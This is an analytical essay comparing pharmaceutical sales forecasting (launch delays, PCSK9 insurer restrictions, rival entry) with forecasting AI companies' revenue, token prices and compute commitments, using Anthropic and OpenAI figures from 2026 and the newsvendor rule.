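The uptake curve starts at launch, and companies tend to expect approval too soon. A British research center that alerts the health service to upcoming drugs asks companies when they expect the European regulator to approve them. In *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016) checked these predictions for drugs and new uses of existing drugs approved from 2009 to 2013. Of the 80 with predictions of both the application date and the approval date, 53.8% were approved later than predicted, 23.8% earlier, and 22.5% within a month of the predicted date.

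For new drugs, predicted approval dates that were too early were off by about 10 months on average, while those that were too late were off by about five months. Across all predictions, approval came an average of roughly four months later than companies said it would. Predictions made more than two years ahead were worse, with 30 of 45 too early and only nine accurate.

The research center uses the dates to help schedule assessments of new drugs, so companies had little to gain from misleading it, and most of the error in their predictions was probably sincere optimism. They did better at predicting when they would apply for approval, which they partly control. The study includes only drugs that won approval, so it leaves out the worst delays.

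A delay costs more than it seems to, because a drug's patent usually expires on a date that doesn't depend on the launch. Suppose the invented drug is due to launch ten years before its patent expires, follows the median curve, stays at $900 million a year after its peak, and loses nearly all its sales to cheap copies once the patent is gone. It would sell $6.9 billion in those ten years, or $6.0 billion if it launched a year late. The company loses the tenth year's $900 million, which is 13% of the total, because the first year's $99 million only arrives later. If the company also values money 10% less for each year it has to wait, the loss is 17%.

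A 10-month delay would cost $750 million. Patent extensions, which the United States and Europe grant for some of the time lost to trials and review, can recover part of this loss. Slow uptake can cost more than a late launch. If the drug launches on time but takes nine years to peak instead of six, it sells $5.6 billion before the patent expires, or 19% less than planned.

Most studies of drug forecasts measure sales from the actual launch, so they don't count errors in the launch date. If the launch is late, a company that built a factory for the planned date has to pay for it in the meantime.

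### Anthropic's slowdown in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reports that after the company presented its growth at a private meeting, some potential investors expected it would have to limit its valuation target. Growth has slowed, but the three quarterly revenue figures are consistent with very different paths for future revenue.

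| Assumption about growth | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 47% a quarter | $24.9 billion | $79 billion |
| Revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion a quarter | $22.4 billion | $39 billion |
| Growth halves each quarter | $20.9 billion | $25.5 billion |
| A simple S-curve through all three quarters | $18.9 billion | $19.5 billion |

The S-curve in the last row is the Bass model without outside influence, with revenue in place of total buyers. It matches all three quarters exactly, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can nearly always pass through three points, so the match is not evidence for the model. The curve levels off at about $19.5 billion a quarter.

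Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, or about $20 billion a quarter, so revenue had passed the S-curve's ceiling one month after the last quarter in the data. The ceiling was too low and close to the latest observation, as Van den Bulte and Lilien would have predicted.

The other three assumptions are still possible. A run rate of $81 billion means October's revenue was about $6.8 billion. If revenue stays at that level in November and December, the quarter will total about $20.3 billion, slightly less than if growth halves. If revenue instead rises 14% in each of those months, as it did in October, the quarter will total about $23.2 billion. Quarterly growth would then be 37%, so the slowdown would appear to be continuing even though monthly growth had recovered.

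The slowdown was uneven. The run rate was $47 billion in May, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, and had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It therefore grew between 11% and 18% a month, depending on when in May the first figure dates from. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion for the end of September, so growth in August and September was at most about 4.5% a month. In October it was 14%.

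Growth has also sped up before. Revenue rose 76% in the third quarter of 2025, from $787 million in the second quarter (Morningstar's figure) to $1.38 billion. It then grew by an average of 85% a quarter over the next two quarters, before jumping 144%. The 47% is the lowest growth rate in this series, which is some evidence of a real slowdown, but the 144% was also much higher than any earlier rate.

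Anthropic itself did not accurately predict its revenue two months ahead. Around the start of June, it told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The actual run rate was at least 30% above that figure, though the company had presented it as a minimum.

### Reasons to doubt an S-curve for AI

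The Bass model assumes a fixed ceiling, but each new AI model can raise it. If AI revenue rises in jumps, as You and Bye suggest, its growth amounts to a series of overlapping S-curves. A forecaster who fits a single curve to the total will mistake the flattening of each one for a ceiling.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to the quality of its models. Customers disliked several Opus releases, while OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. Other people have blamed the time of year. Before Anthropic published its October figure, Mowshowitz predicted that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the figure fits that prediction. But some of that growth would be customers switching from rivals, which is weak evidence of how large the whole market can get. Lilien and colleagues recommend the Bass model for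 products without close competitors, so it suits the AI market as a whole better than it suits Anthropic or OpenAI alone.

A second problem is that the basic Bass model counts only each customer's first purchase, but much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers who buy more. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for any who left. Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it had been a year before. If the two figures cover the same customers and period, about three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who were already paying a year earlier.

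The number of customers who spend at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900, but many of these may be existing customers who increased their spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that about 250 customers spend at least $10 million. One reason spending can rise this much without new customers is that agents, according to Anthropic, use more computing than its other products.

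Spending per customer has a ceiling too. Sacra reports that customers spending more than $100,000 paid $26.1 billion in the year to September. If their spending grew ninefold in each of the next three years, they would pay $19 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of the world economy. Growth from existing customers must slow before then, but this calculation doesn't show when.

Supply may also have limited Anthropic's sales, as it limited Ozempic's. If so, Anthropic's revenue reflects how fast it could find chips, not how much customers wanted to buy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, roughly half of what You estimates it spent on compute and infrastructure in that quarter. Nolan quotes the filing's statement that such compute "currently costs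 significantly more" than compute under long contracts. A company with spare capacity would have little reason to pay extra, unless it needed the chips for training.

The evidence that supply held back Anthropic's growth is mixed, because the company was also lowering prices, which a seller that can't meet demand doesn't usually do. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If customers had bought just as much without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. Still, Anthropic may have had to match its rivals' prices on some models while it ran short of capacity for others.

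### What would count as evidence of slowing

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a better measure of growth than either company's alone, because switching between them mostly cancels out. That growth has already slowed. The combined run rate doubled in roughly the four months before August 2026, then rose only about 25% in the next three months. Differences in dates and accounting are too small to explain the slowdown.

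One slow period could still be a gap between two jumps, so the response to a new model is more informative. If either company releases a model that customers agree is much better at paid work, and combined revenue growth doesn't speed up over the next few months, model quality is probably no longer what limits sales. A release that only moves customers from one company to the other would also suggest that the market is near its ceiling.

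Retention would give an earlier warning of a slowdown than total revenue. A fall from 900% to 300% would still mean very fast growth, but it would show that existing customers were running out of new work to give the models. If retention fell to about 100%, all further growth would have to come from new customers, and the Bass model would fit AI much better than it does now.

A company's compute purchases help show whether its sales growth is slowing because of weak demand or short supply. If the company is still paying extra for short-term capacity, it may lack chips. If it had already stopped buying short-term compute when growth slowed, or is using less than its contracts require it to pay for, customers don't want more at current prices.

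The amount of revenue added each quarter can also show when a company has passed the midpoint of an S-curve, since a symmetrical curve is steepest at half its ceiling. Anthropic added $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. If the second quarter had been the midpoint, the ceiling would be no more than about twice that quarter's revenue, or $23 billion a quarter. Anthropic will pass that level in the fourth quarter if November and December each match October's growth. A full year of shrinking additions would be much stronger evidence, because it would include every season and probably at least one major new model from each company.

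## Prices, insurers and competitors

A drug sales forecast can get the number of patients and the speed of uptake right and still be badly wrong about revenue. Insurers may refuse to pay, or pay far less than the list price, and rival drugs may take customers. AI companies don't deal with insurers, but the price of a given level of AI ability falls every year, and many customers can move to a rival within weeks.

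### From list price to revenue

An American drug maker usually pays part of the list price back to the insurer, or to the pharmacy benefit manager that runs the insurer's drug coverage. In return for this rebate, its drug normally gets better coverage than a rival. In late 2014, AbbVie priced Viekira Pak, a hepatitis C treatment, at $83,319 per course, against $94,500 for Gilead's Harvoni. *2015 Drugs to Watch* (Jago, 2015) reports that Express Scripts, the largest benefit manager, agreed to replace Harvoni with Viekira Pak for an undisclosed price, said to be near the European range of about $51,000 to $61,000. CVS Health and the insurer Anthem chose Harvoni, presumably also at a discount.

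Many insurers also require prior authorization, meaning the doctor must show that a patient meets the insurer's conditions before the insurer will pay. Even when the insurer approves, some patients don't fill the prescription once they see their share of the cost.

Suppose doctors write 100 prescriptions for a drug with a list price of $14,000 a year. Insurers reject 60, patients collect 30 of the other 40, and the rebate is 30%. The sponsor receives $294,000. A forecaster who accounted for the rebate but not the lost prescriptions would have expected $980,000, more than three times as much.

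### The PCSK9 drugs

PCSK9 inhibitors are injections that lower "bad" cholesterol by up to 60% when patients add them to statins, the standard cholesterol pills. The FDA approved two in 2015, Sanofi and Regeneron's Praluent and Amgen's Repatha. In March 2015, Jago put the consensus forecasts for 2019 sales at $4.4 billion for Praluent and $1.9 billion for Repatha. Analysts at Leerink Partners thought the market could peak at nearly $11 billion a year, according to Xconomy's *Take a Grain of Salt (Or Two) With New Cholesterol Drug Predictions*.

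Insurers had just been surprised by the cost of Sovaldi, an earlier hepatitis C drug from Gilead. In January 2014, analysts expected it to sell $2.4 billion that year, but it sold $8.6 billion in the first nine months, at $84,000 a course. Some observers still doubted that insurers could limit use of the cholesterol drugs. One person quoted in PharmaLive's *How The New Cholesterol Drugs From Amgen And Regeneron* thought that UnitedHealth's benefit manager had the best chance of enforcing restrictions, and that many patients would get around those set by other managers.

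Very few did. Insurers rejected up to 63% of prescriptions, and patients never collected many of the rest, according to *Trends in PCSK9 Inhibitor Prescriptions before and after the Price Reduction*. It cites a study of 368,624 eligible patients, of whom only 1,753 had a prescription almost two years after the drugs became available. That is about 0.5%. (The paper prints "<0.05%", which doesn't match its own numbers.)

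The insurers' reasons were mostly financial. Generic statins cost less than $100 a year and the new drugs about $14,000. *Economic Evaluation of PCSK9 Inhibitors in Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* estimates that the drugs would have been reasonable value for the American health system at $4,250 a year, but that a private insurer would have broken even only at $600.

High forecasts probably made the restrictions tighter. A nonprofit that assesses drug prices had predicted that the two drugs would cost payers $7.2 billion in their first year. They sold about $83 million, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Where are those missing billions in new-product pharma sales?* (2016), which notes that such estimates assumed high uptake and little discounting, and that the predictions themselves led payers to limit access. (The figures come from Broder's firm, whose published study gave a lower ratio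 for these drugs, 37.5.)

| Forecast | Forecast sales | Actual sales | Forecast-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs, first year (nonprofit) | $7.2 billion | $83 million | 87 |
| Praluent, 2019 (consensus, March 2015) | $4.4 billion | about $0.29 billion | 15 |
| Repatha, 2019 (consensus, March 2015) | $1.9 billion | $0.66 billion | 2.8 |
| Both drugs, 2019 | $6.3 billion | about $0.95 billion | 6.6 |

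The 2019 sales are the companies' own figures. Analysts were wrong about the class's sales and about which drug would lead it. They expected Praluent to outsell Repatha by more than two to one, but the reverse happened.

Amgen cut Repatha's list price by 60% in October 2018, to $5,850 a year, and Sanofi and Regeneron did the same with Praluent a few months later. Repatha's revenue still rose 20% in 2019, partly because insurers had already been getting discounts, so the price they paid fell by less than 60%. Repatha's sales didn't pass the level forecast for 2019 until 2024, when they reached $2.2 billion.

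China offers a clearer case of a price cut that increased revenue. When the government negotiated lower prices and added the drugs to public insurance, patients' average yearly cost fell 93%, from about $4,900 to $340. *Impact of national drug price negotiation policy on the accessibility and utilization* found that total spending on both drugs barely changed in the first month and then rose steadily. Because the lower prices and insurance coverage began together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

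### Rivals that forecasters leave out

A forecaster knows which rival drugs are already on sale but has to guess which of those in trials will reach the market. The forecaster may be tempted to leave out the drugs in trials, because no single one is certain to succeed. About 20 PCSK9 inhibitors were in development when Praluent and Repatha were the front-runners, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PCSK9 inhibitors*.

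More rivals usually follow. Cha and Yu (2014), in *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, studied 492 launches in 131 drug classes that had at least two successful drugs. A third drug arrived in 84 of those classes, so a forecast for the second drug that assumed no third would have been wrong 64% of the time. A fourth arrived in 52 of the 131 classes.

Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, measured what a rival costs. They took 50 drugs that were second, third or fourth in their class and no real improvement on earlier ones, and estimated each drug's peak share of prescriptions in its first four years:

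*second drug's peak share = 23% + 0.46 × its share of promotional spending − 0.9 points per quarter of delay − 6 points if a third drug arrives*

If a second drug launches two years after the first and does 53% of the advertising, the average in the sample, it gets 40% of the market if no third drug arrives and 34% if one does. Each point of share is worth $45 million a year to the invented drug in the worked example, so overlooking a third entrant would make its forecast $270 million a year too high. Third entrants typically peaked at 17% of the market and fourth entrants at 12%, partly because they advertised less. The formula's median error was 2.9 percentage points, measured on the same drugs used to derive the formula.

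Cha and Yu found a much weaker advantage for the first drug in a class. Ten years after the class began, the first drug's share of sales was only six percentage points above an equal share, and it led the market in fewer than half of the classes. A head start of a year or less gave no advantage, and arriving fifth was hardly worse than arriving second. Their sample excluded every drug that sold less than $100 million a year, which would leave out many latecomers that failed. Régnier and Ridley excluded drugs that were clearly better than their predecessors, so the late entrants in their sample had little besides advertising to help them gain sales.

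Better drugs can overcome a late start. L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* found that 22 of 189 later entrants did better against the first drug than their order of entry would predict, and most of the 22 were more effective or safer. None of the 22 came from small companies, which had launched more than 40 of the 189.

### Falling token prices and demand

AI companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a better one at the same price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the model versions sold from early 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from most AI companies. The price of a given level of ability fell 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid fell only 17% a year because they kept moving to better models.

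If token prices fall 71% a year, customers have to use 3.4 times as many tokens each year to keep revenue level, compared with 1.2 times as many if prices fall 17%. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the overall fall in token prices since 2020 at about 600-fold but finds no steady decline for flagship models, so a forecast for a company that earns most of its money from its best model should use a figure closer to 17%.

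Whether a price cut raises revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls 1%. For small changes:

*percentage change in revenue ≈ (elasticity − 1) × percentage cut in price*

A price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. In the table, the hypothetical company from earlier, which sells $9 billion of tokens a year at $3 per million, halves its price.

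| Elasticity | Tokens per account per year | Revenue | Revenue minus running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 billion | $9.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 0.7 | 16.2 billion | $7.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 1.11 | 21.6 billion | $9.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 1.5 | 28.3 billion | $12.7 billion | $4.2 billion |

The last column assumes that serving a million tokens costs $1. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, when revenue rises by 41%, the company has less money left for research and training unless its serving costs also fall.

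Zhang and colleagues estimated the figure of about 0.7 by comparing model versions with different prices. They warn that expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the 1.11 by comparing companies that sell the same open model at different prices. Much of that response is buyers moving from one seller to another, so the paper concludes that total demand responds less, at least in the short run. Over several years it may respond more, as businesses find new uses.

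Falling prices can't explain most of the growth in token use so far. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price paid fell by less than half. Better models, new uses and OpenRouter's own popularity must account for nearly all of the growth.

Anthropic's filing shows the same thing on a larger scale. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. They lowered its average price by a little over 3%, while usage rose by about half. The cuts made up for the lost revenue if they brought in at least 3.5% more usage, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

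### Moving between models

On OpenRouter, a developer can change models by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues found that a top model version loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. About four-fifths of the lost share goes to rivals' newer models. Share halves in nine weeks for programming, but in seven months for role-play.

A version can lose market share without losing much revenue. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical top version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. OpenRouter also attracts buyers who want to be able to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts aren't on it. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms buying models through Microsoft's cloud used only one model in a given month, and most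 of the others gave one model over 90% of their usage.

The companies' results in 2026 suggest that large customers also switch providers, though more slowly. OpenAI lost coding and business customers to Anthropic early in the year and was worried about how many ChatGPT subscribers were canceling, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. OpenAI did better in the third quarter, when Anthropic had unpopular releases. Forlini relays a report that the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, was partly to blame for the company's flat run rate. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. Google's Neon model, released later that month, was gaining share on OpenRouter.

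Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading AI companies can charge. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that in early December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

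Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes this partly to the work of switching, since customers would have to rebuild their software connections, prompts and tests. According to the paper, that work should slow customers but not stop them if the price gap is large enough.

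### Patents and insurers

A patent protects a drug from copies for years, and nothing similar protects an AI model. But patents don't keep out different drugs for the same disease, and some forecasters treat these rivals as seriously as copies. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes a model for valuing treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The model normally assumes that a drug keeps its market for 12 years after approval, but ends that period a year after a newer drug is approved. Under a similar rule, an AI model would have almost no protected period. Zhang and colleagues counted more than one comparable rival release every two weeks over the life of a leading model.

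A company's lead lasts longer than any one of its models, because the data and methods behind one version carry over to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead, the lead halves in roughly 12 to 17 months. A forecast for an AI company therefore depends partly on how good its next several models will be compared with its competitors' models.

No insurer stands between an AI company and its customers. The people who decide to use a model mostly work for the business that pays for it, and can judge whether it's worth the money. Applications on OpenRouter typically put a new top model among their ten most-used within a week of its release. By comparison, only one eligible patient in 200 had a prescription for a PCSK9 drug after two years. An AI forecast is therefore much less likely to fail the way the PCSK9 forecasts did. But the same freedom lets customers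 leave quickly, which is dangerous for a company with large fixed costs.

### Adding up rivals' forecasts

Even if rival companies all estimate the size of a market correctly, some of their sales forecasts can be too high and none too low. In L.E.K. Consulting's benchmarks for a market with three drugs, the first gets 43% of sales, the second 31% and the third 26%. Suppose all three companies correctly forecast a $1 billion market, but each expects to be the leader. Each then forecasts sales of $430 million, for a total of $1.29 billion. One forecast is exactly right, and the others are 1.4 and 1.7 times actual sales.

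Adding up forecasts can also expose a mistake about the whole market. The consensus figures that Jago reported in 2015 imply 2019 sales of $23.4 billion for four hepatitis C drugs from Gilead, AbbVie and Merck. The three companies' hepatitis C sales in 2019, including newer drugs, were about $6 billion. Even if some analysts counted Harvoni twice, under Sovaldi as well as under its own name, the forecast total without the double counting would still be $16.7 billion. Part of the gap between forecast and actual sales came from discounts, and part came from the drugs curing patients, who then no longer needed them.

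The same check is possible for AI. OpenAI's forecast of its own 2030 revenue and Goldman's forecast for Anthropic add up to about $1.04 trillion, without counting Google, Amazon or any Chinese company. If customers spend $1 trillion on AI models that year and other suppliers get 30% of it, the two forecasts will together be about 1.5 times too high, even though a forecast of a $1 trillion market would be right. The two companies' early forecasts for 2026, by contrast, added up to too little.

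If each AI company orders compute to match its own forecast, the orders can add up to far more than the market needs.

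## Turning a revenue forecast into spending commitments

AI companies have to order compute well before they know how much they will sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so the company had to decide then how much it would need in 2027. Drug companies have the same problem with factories. Dendreon expanded to three plants for a cancer drug, but sales never much exceeded a quarter of what the plants could make, and the company went bankrupt.

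### From revenue to compute

A few steps turn a revenue forecast into a compute forecast:

*compute needed = expected usage × compute per unit of use ÷ efficiency gain + compute for research*

Expected usage is forecast revenue divided by forecast price. The efficiency gain is how many times more work a dollar of compute will do by then, thanks to better chips and software. Research, including training new models, also needs compute, in an amount that doesn't depend on sales.

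Suppose the hypothetical AI company from earlier expects its token business to grow from $9 billion to $36 billion a year. It expects the price to fall from $3 to $2 per million tokens, so it would have to serve 18 quadrillion tokens, six times as many as now. Serving a million tokens costs $1 today, and the company expects doubled efficiency to cut that to $0.50, so serving customers would cost $9 billion. The company wants another $9 billion of compute for research, so it commits to buying $18 billion of compute.

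| What happens | Tokens served | Compute to serve them | Total compute needed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as forecast | 18 quadrillion | $9.0 billion | $18.0 billion | $36 billion |
| Price falls to $1.50 | 24 quadrillion | $12.0 billion | $21.0 billion | $36 billion |
| Serving a million tokens costs $0.75 | 18 quadrillion | $13.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $36 billion |
| Revenue is 25% lower | 13.5 quadrillion | $6.8 billion | $15.8 billion | $27 billion |
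| All three | 18 quadrillion | $13.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $27 billion |

If only the revenue forecast is wrong, the company needs 12.5% less compute but has 25% less money to pay for it, because research still needs as much compute as planned. With all three errors, it sells a quarter less than forecast and needs a quarter more compute. In practice, the errors in price and serving cost partly cancel, since companies tend to cut prices when serving gets cheaper.

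Efficiency is probably the hardest input to forecast. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $2.4 billion. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, so the serving cost per dollar of revenue fell from about $0.88 to $0.15. A forecaster who predicted revenue perfectly but assumed that serving costs would grow in proportion would have forecast serving costs of $14 billion, about six times the actual figure. Some of the fall in cost per dollar of revenue may reflect higher-priced models or fuller use of existing capacity.

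Kahn also puts Anthropic's research compute for the half year at $9.7 billion. That looks too high, because figures from the company's filing, reported in AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), imply that all its compute and infrastructure cost about $9 billion in those six months. By either estimate, roughly three-quarters or more of the compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. The sales forecast therefore matters more for how much compute Anthropic can afford than for how much it wants.

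Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company chooses its total compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research. In a simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it to serve customers, who would pay $150 billion. If demand is lower, more of the compute goes to research, so the company trains better models but earns less. In this example, it would lose money if demand fell more than a third below plan, even with no other costs.

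Converting dollars into physical capacity adds another error. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of data center power. Amodei has estimated that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, $100 billion would pay for 5 gigawatts for two years at most. Either most of the capacity will arrive late in the ten years, or it will be much cheaper than Amodei's estimate, or Anthropic will pay far more than $100 billion.

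### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. By July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a higher figure, and a presentation that month put the total at about $856 billion, 43% above the February target. Stan cautions that the February figure covered compute while the July figure also included infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition. OpenAI's forecast of 2030 revenue rose by only 25% between April and July.

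Plans are easier to change than contracts. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimates that OpenAI's disclosed contracts will cost $614 billion through 2030 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The largest contracts are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and most run for five to eight years. Moerdler expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, a year after OpenAI's targets end.

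OpenAI's plan leaves little room for a shortfall. If its revenue grows steadily from the $105 billion it forecasts for 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, it will take in about $880 billion from 2026 through 2030, barely more than the $856 billion it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure. If revenue is a quarter lower, that spending alone will exceed revenue by almost $200 billion. Some of it may pay for equipment that still brings in revenue after 2030.

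Anthropic's commitments are larger in total but cover a longer period. Its amended filing of November 2 listed $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

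Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than its customers have committed to spend with it. In June 2026 customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reports, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's October filing listed seven main compute deals worth $630 billion, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company can't cancel 70% of them by value. That is $441 billion, about 40 times what customers had contracted for. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would narrow the gap.

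Whether Anthropic can comfortably pay the next year's bill depends on which of the growth paths from earlier it follows.

| Assumption about revenue | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Revenue per dollar of commitments due |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at October's pace | $81 billion | $1.15 |
| Growth halves each quarter | $94 billion | $1.34 |
| Rises by $5.4 billion a quarter | $122 billion | $1.72 |
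| Grows 47% a quarter | $194 billion | $2.74 |

Anthropic could cover these payments from revenue even if it stopped growing, but it would have little left for salaries and other costs. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. The table leaves out any extra compute Anthropic buys at short notice.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow more than Anthropic's to match its spending commitments. Anthropic's commitments from October 2026 to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, 31% above its October revenue run rate. If OpenAI's $614 billion in commitments is spread evenly over 2026 through 2030, it averages $123 billion a year. That is about two and a half times OpenAI's run rate, or 1.75 times if it counted revenue as Anthropic does.

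### How much capacity to book

A newspaper seller who buys copies in the morning and can't return the unsold ones has the same problem as a company booking compute. If a paper costs $1 and sells for $2, buying one more is worth it only if the chance of selling it is at least half. Economists call the general solution the newsvendor rule. If a dollar of compute earns *r* dollars when customers use it and nothing when they don't, the last dollar booked pays for itself only if the chance of using it is at least 1/*r*. So the company should book enough to cover demand up to this point in its range:

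*percentile of demand to cover = (r − 1) ÷ r*

The formula's target percentile equals a company's compute gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for compute. Tully reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of 52%. The target is therefore the 52nd percentile, the level that demand has a 52% chance of staying below. AdValorem reports that the margin fell from 52% to 42% in the third quarter, which lowers the target to the 42nd percentile.

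The table shows what happens to a company that books $100 of compute and plans to use all of it.

| Revenue per dollar of compute in use | Percentile of demand to cover | Revenue if demand meets the plan | Revenue if demand is 75% of the plan | Demand needed to cover the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.08 (Anthropic, second quarter) | 52nd | $208 | $156 | 48% of the plan |
| $1.72 (Anthropic, third quarter) | 42nd | $172 | $129 | 58% of the plan |
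| $1.30 | 23rd | $130 | $97.50 | 77% of the plan |

If demand reaches only 75% of the plan, the forecast was 1.33 times the actual figure, which matches the median error of Austrian drug sponsors. A company that planned to earn $2.08 per dollar of compute would still comfortably cover its compute bill, but one that planned to earn $1.30 would not.

The rule's result depends heavily on how *r* is defined. Anthropic's $2.08 is its revenue divided by all its compute spending, including research. Dividing first-half revenue by the cost of serving customers alone gives about $6.80, and under the rule Anthropic would then cover demand up to the 85th percentile. The higher figure is better for deciding whether to add chips to serve customers, but using it assumes that research pays for itself some other way. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned only 69 cents of revenue per dollar of compute,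 so under the rule it would have booked no compute, even though its revenue more than quadrupled over the next two quarters.

The newsvendor rule also ignores bankruptcy, since it only balances average gains against average losses. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, Amodei instead says he wants to buy an amount of compute that Anthropic could pay for even in the 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than nine out of ten.

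Suppose a company's middle estimate is that customers will use $100 billion of compute, with a one-in-ten chance that they will use $50 billion or less. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute used, $50 billion of use brings in $104 billion, so under Amodei's test the company can book $104 billion of compute. The newsvendor rule gives about the same amount. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance of $25 billion or less, the company can book only $52 billion under Amodei's test, but the newsvendor rule still gives a little over $100 billion because the middle estimate is unchanged. Amodei's test is therefore much stricter for a company that is very unsure of its growth.

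At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said the size of the buffer was "basically determined by my margins", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. That holds for both rules, because a company with higher margins can cover its bill with less demand.

A demand forecast can be wrong by more than any margin covers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei gave the example of a company with a run rate of $10 billion at the start of 2026 that expects to grow tenfold every year, reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If it grows fivefold a year instead, it reaches $250 billion, and if the growth comes a year late, it reaches $100 billion. If the company had bought $1 trillion of compute a year, it would go bankrupt in either case. Launching a year late cost the invented drug only 13% of its sales before the patent expired. A delay costs an AI company more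 because it grows so much faster.

### Dendreon

Dendreon made Provenge, a treatment for advanced prostate cancer, separately for each patient. A clinic collected the patient's white blood cells and a courier took them to a Dendreon plant, where staff treated the cells so they would attack the tumor. The process took less than three days, according to Dendreon's *Form 10-K* for 2010. The company couldn't stockpile doses, so it needed enough capacity for however many patients came at once. Unused compute can't be saved for a busier month either.

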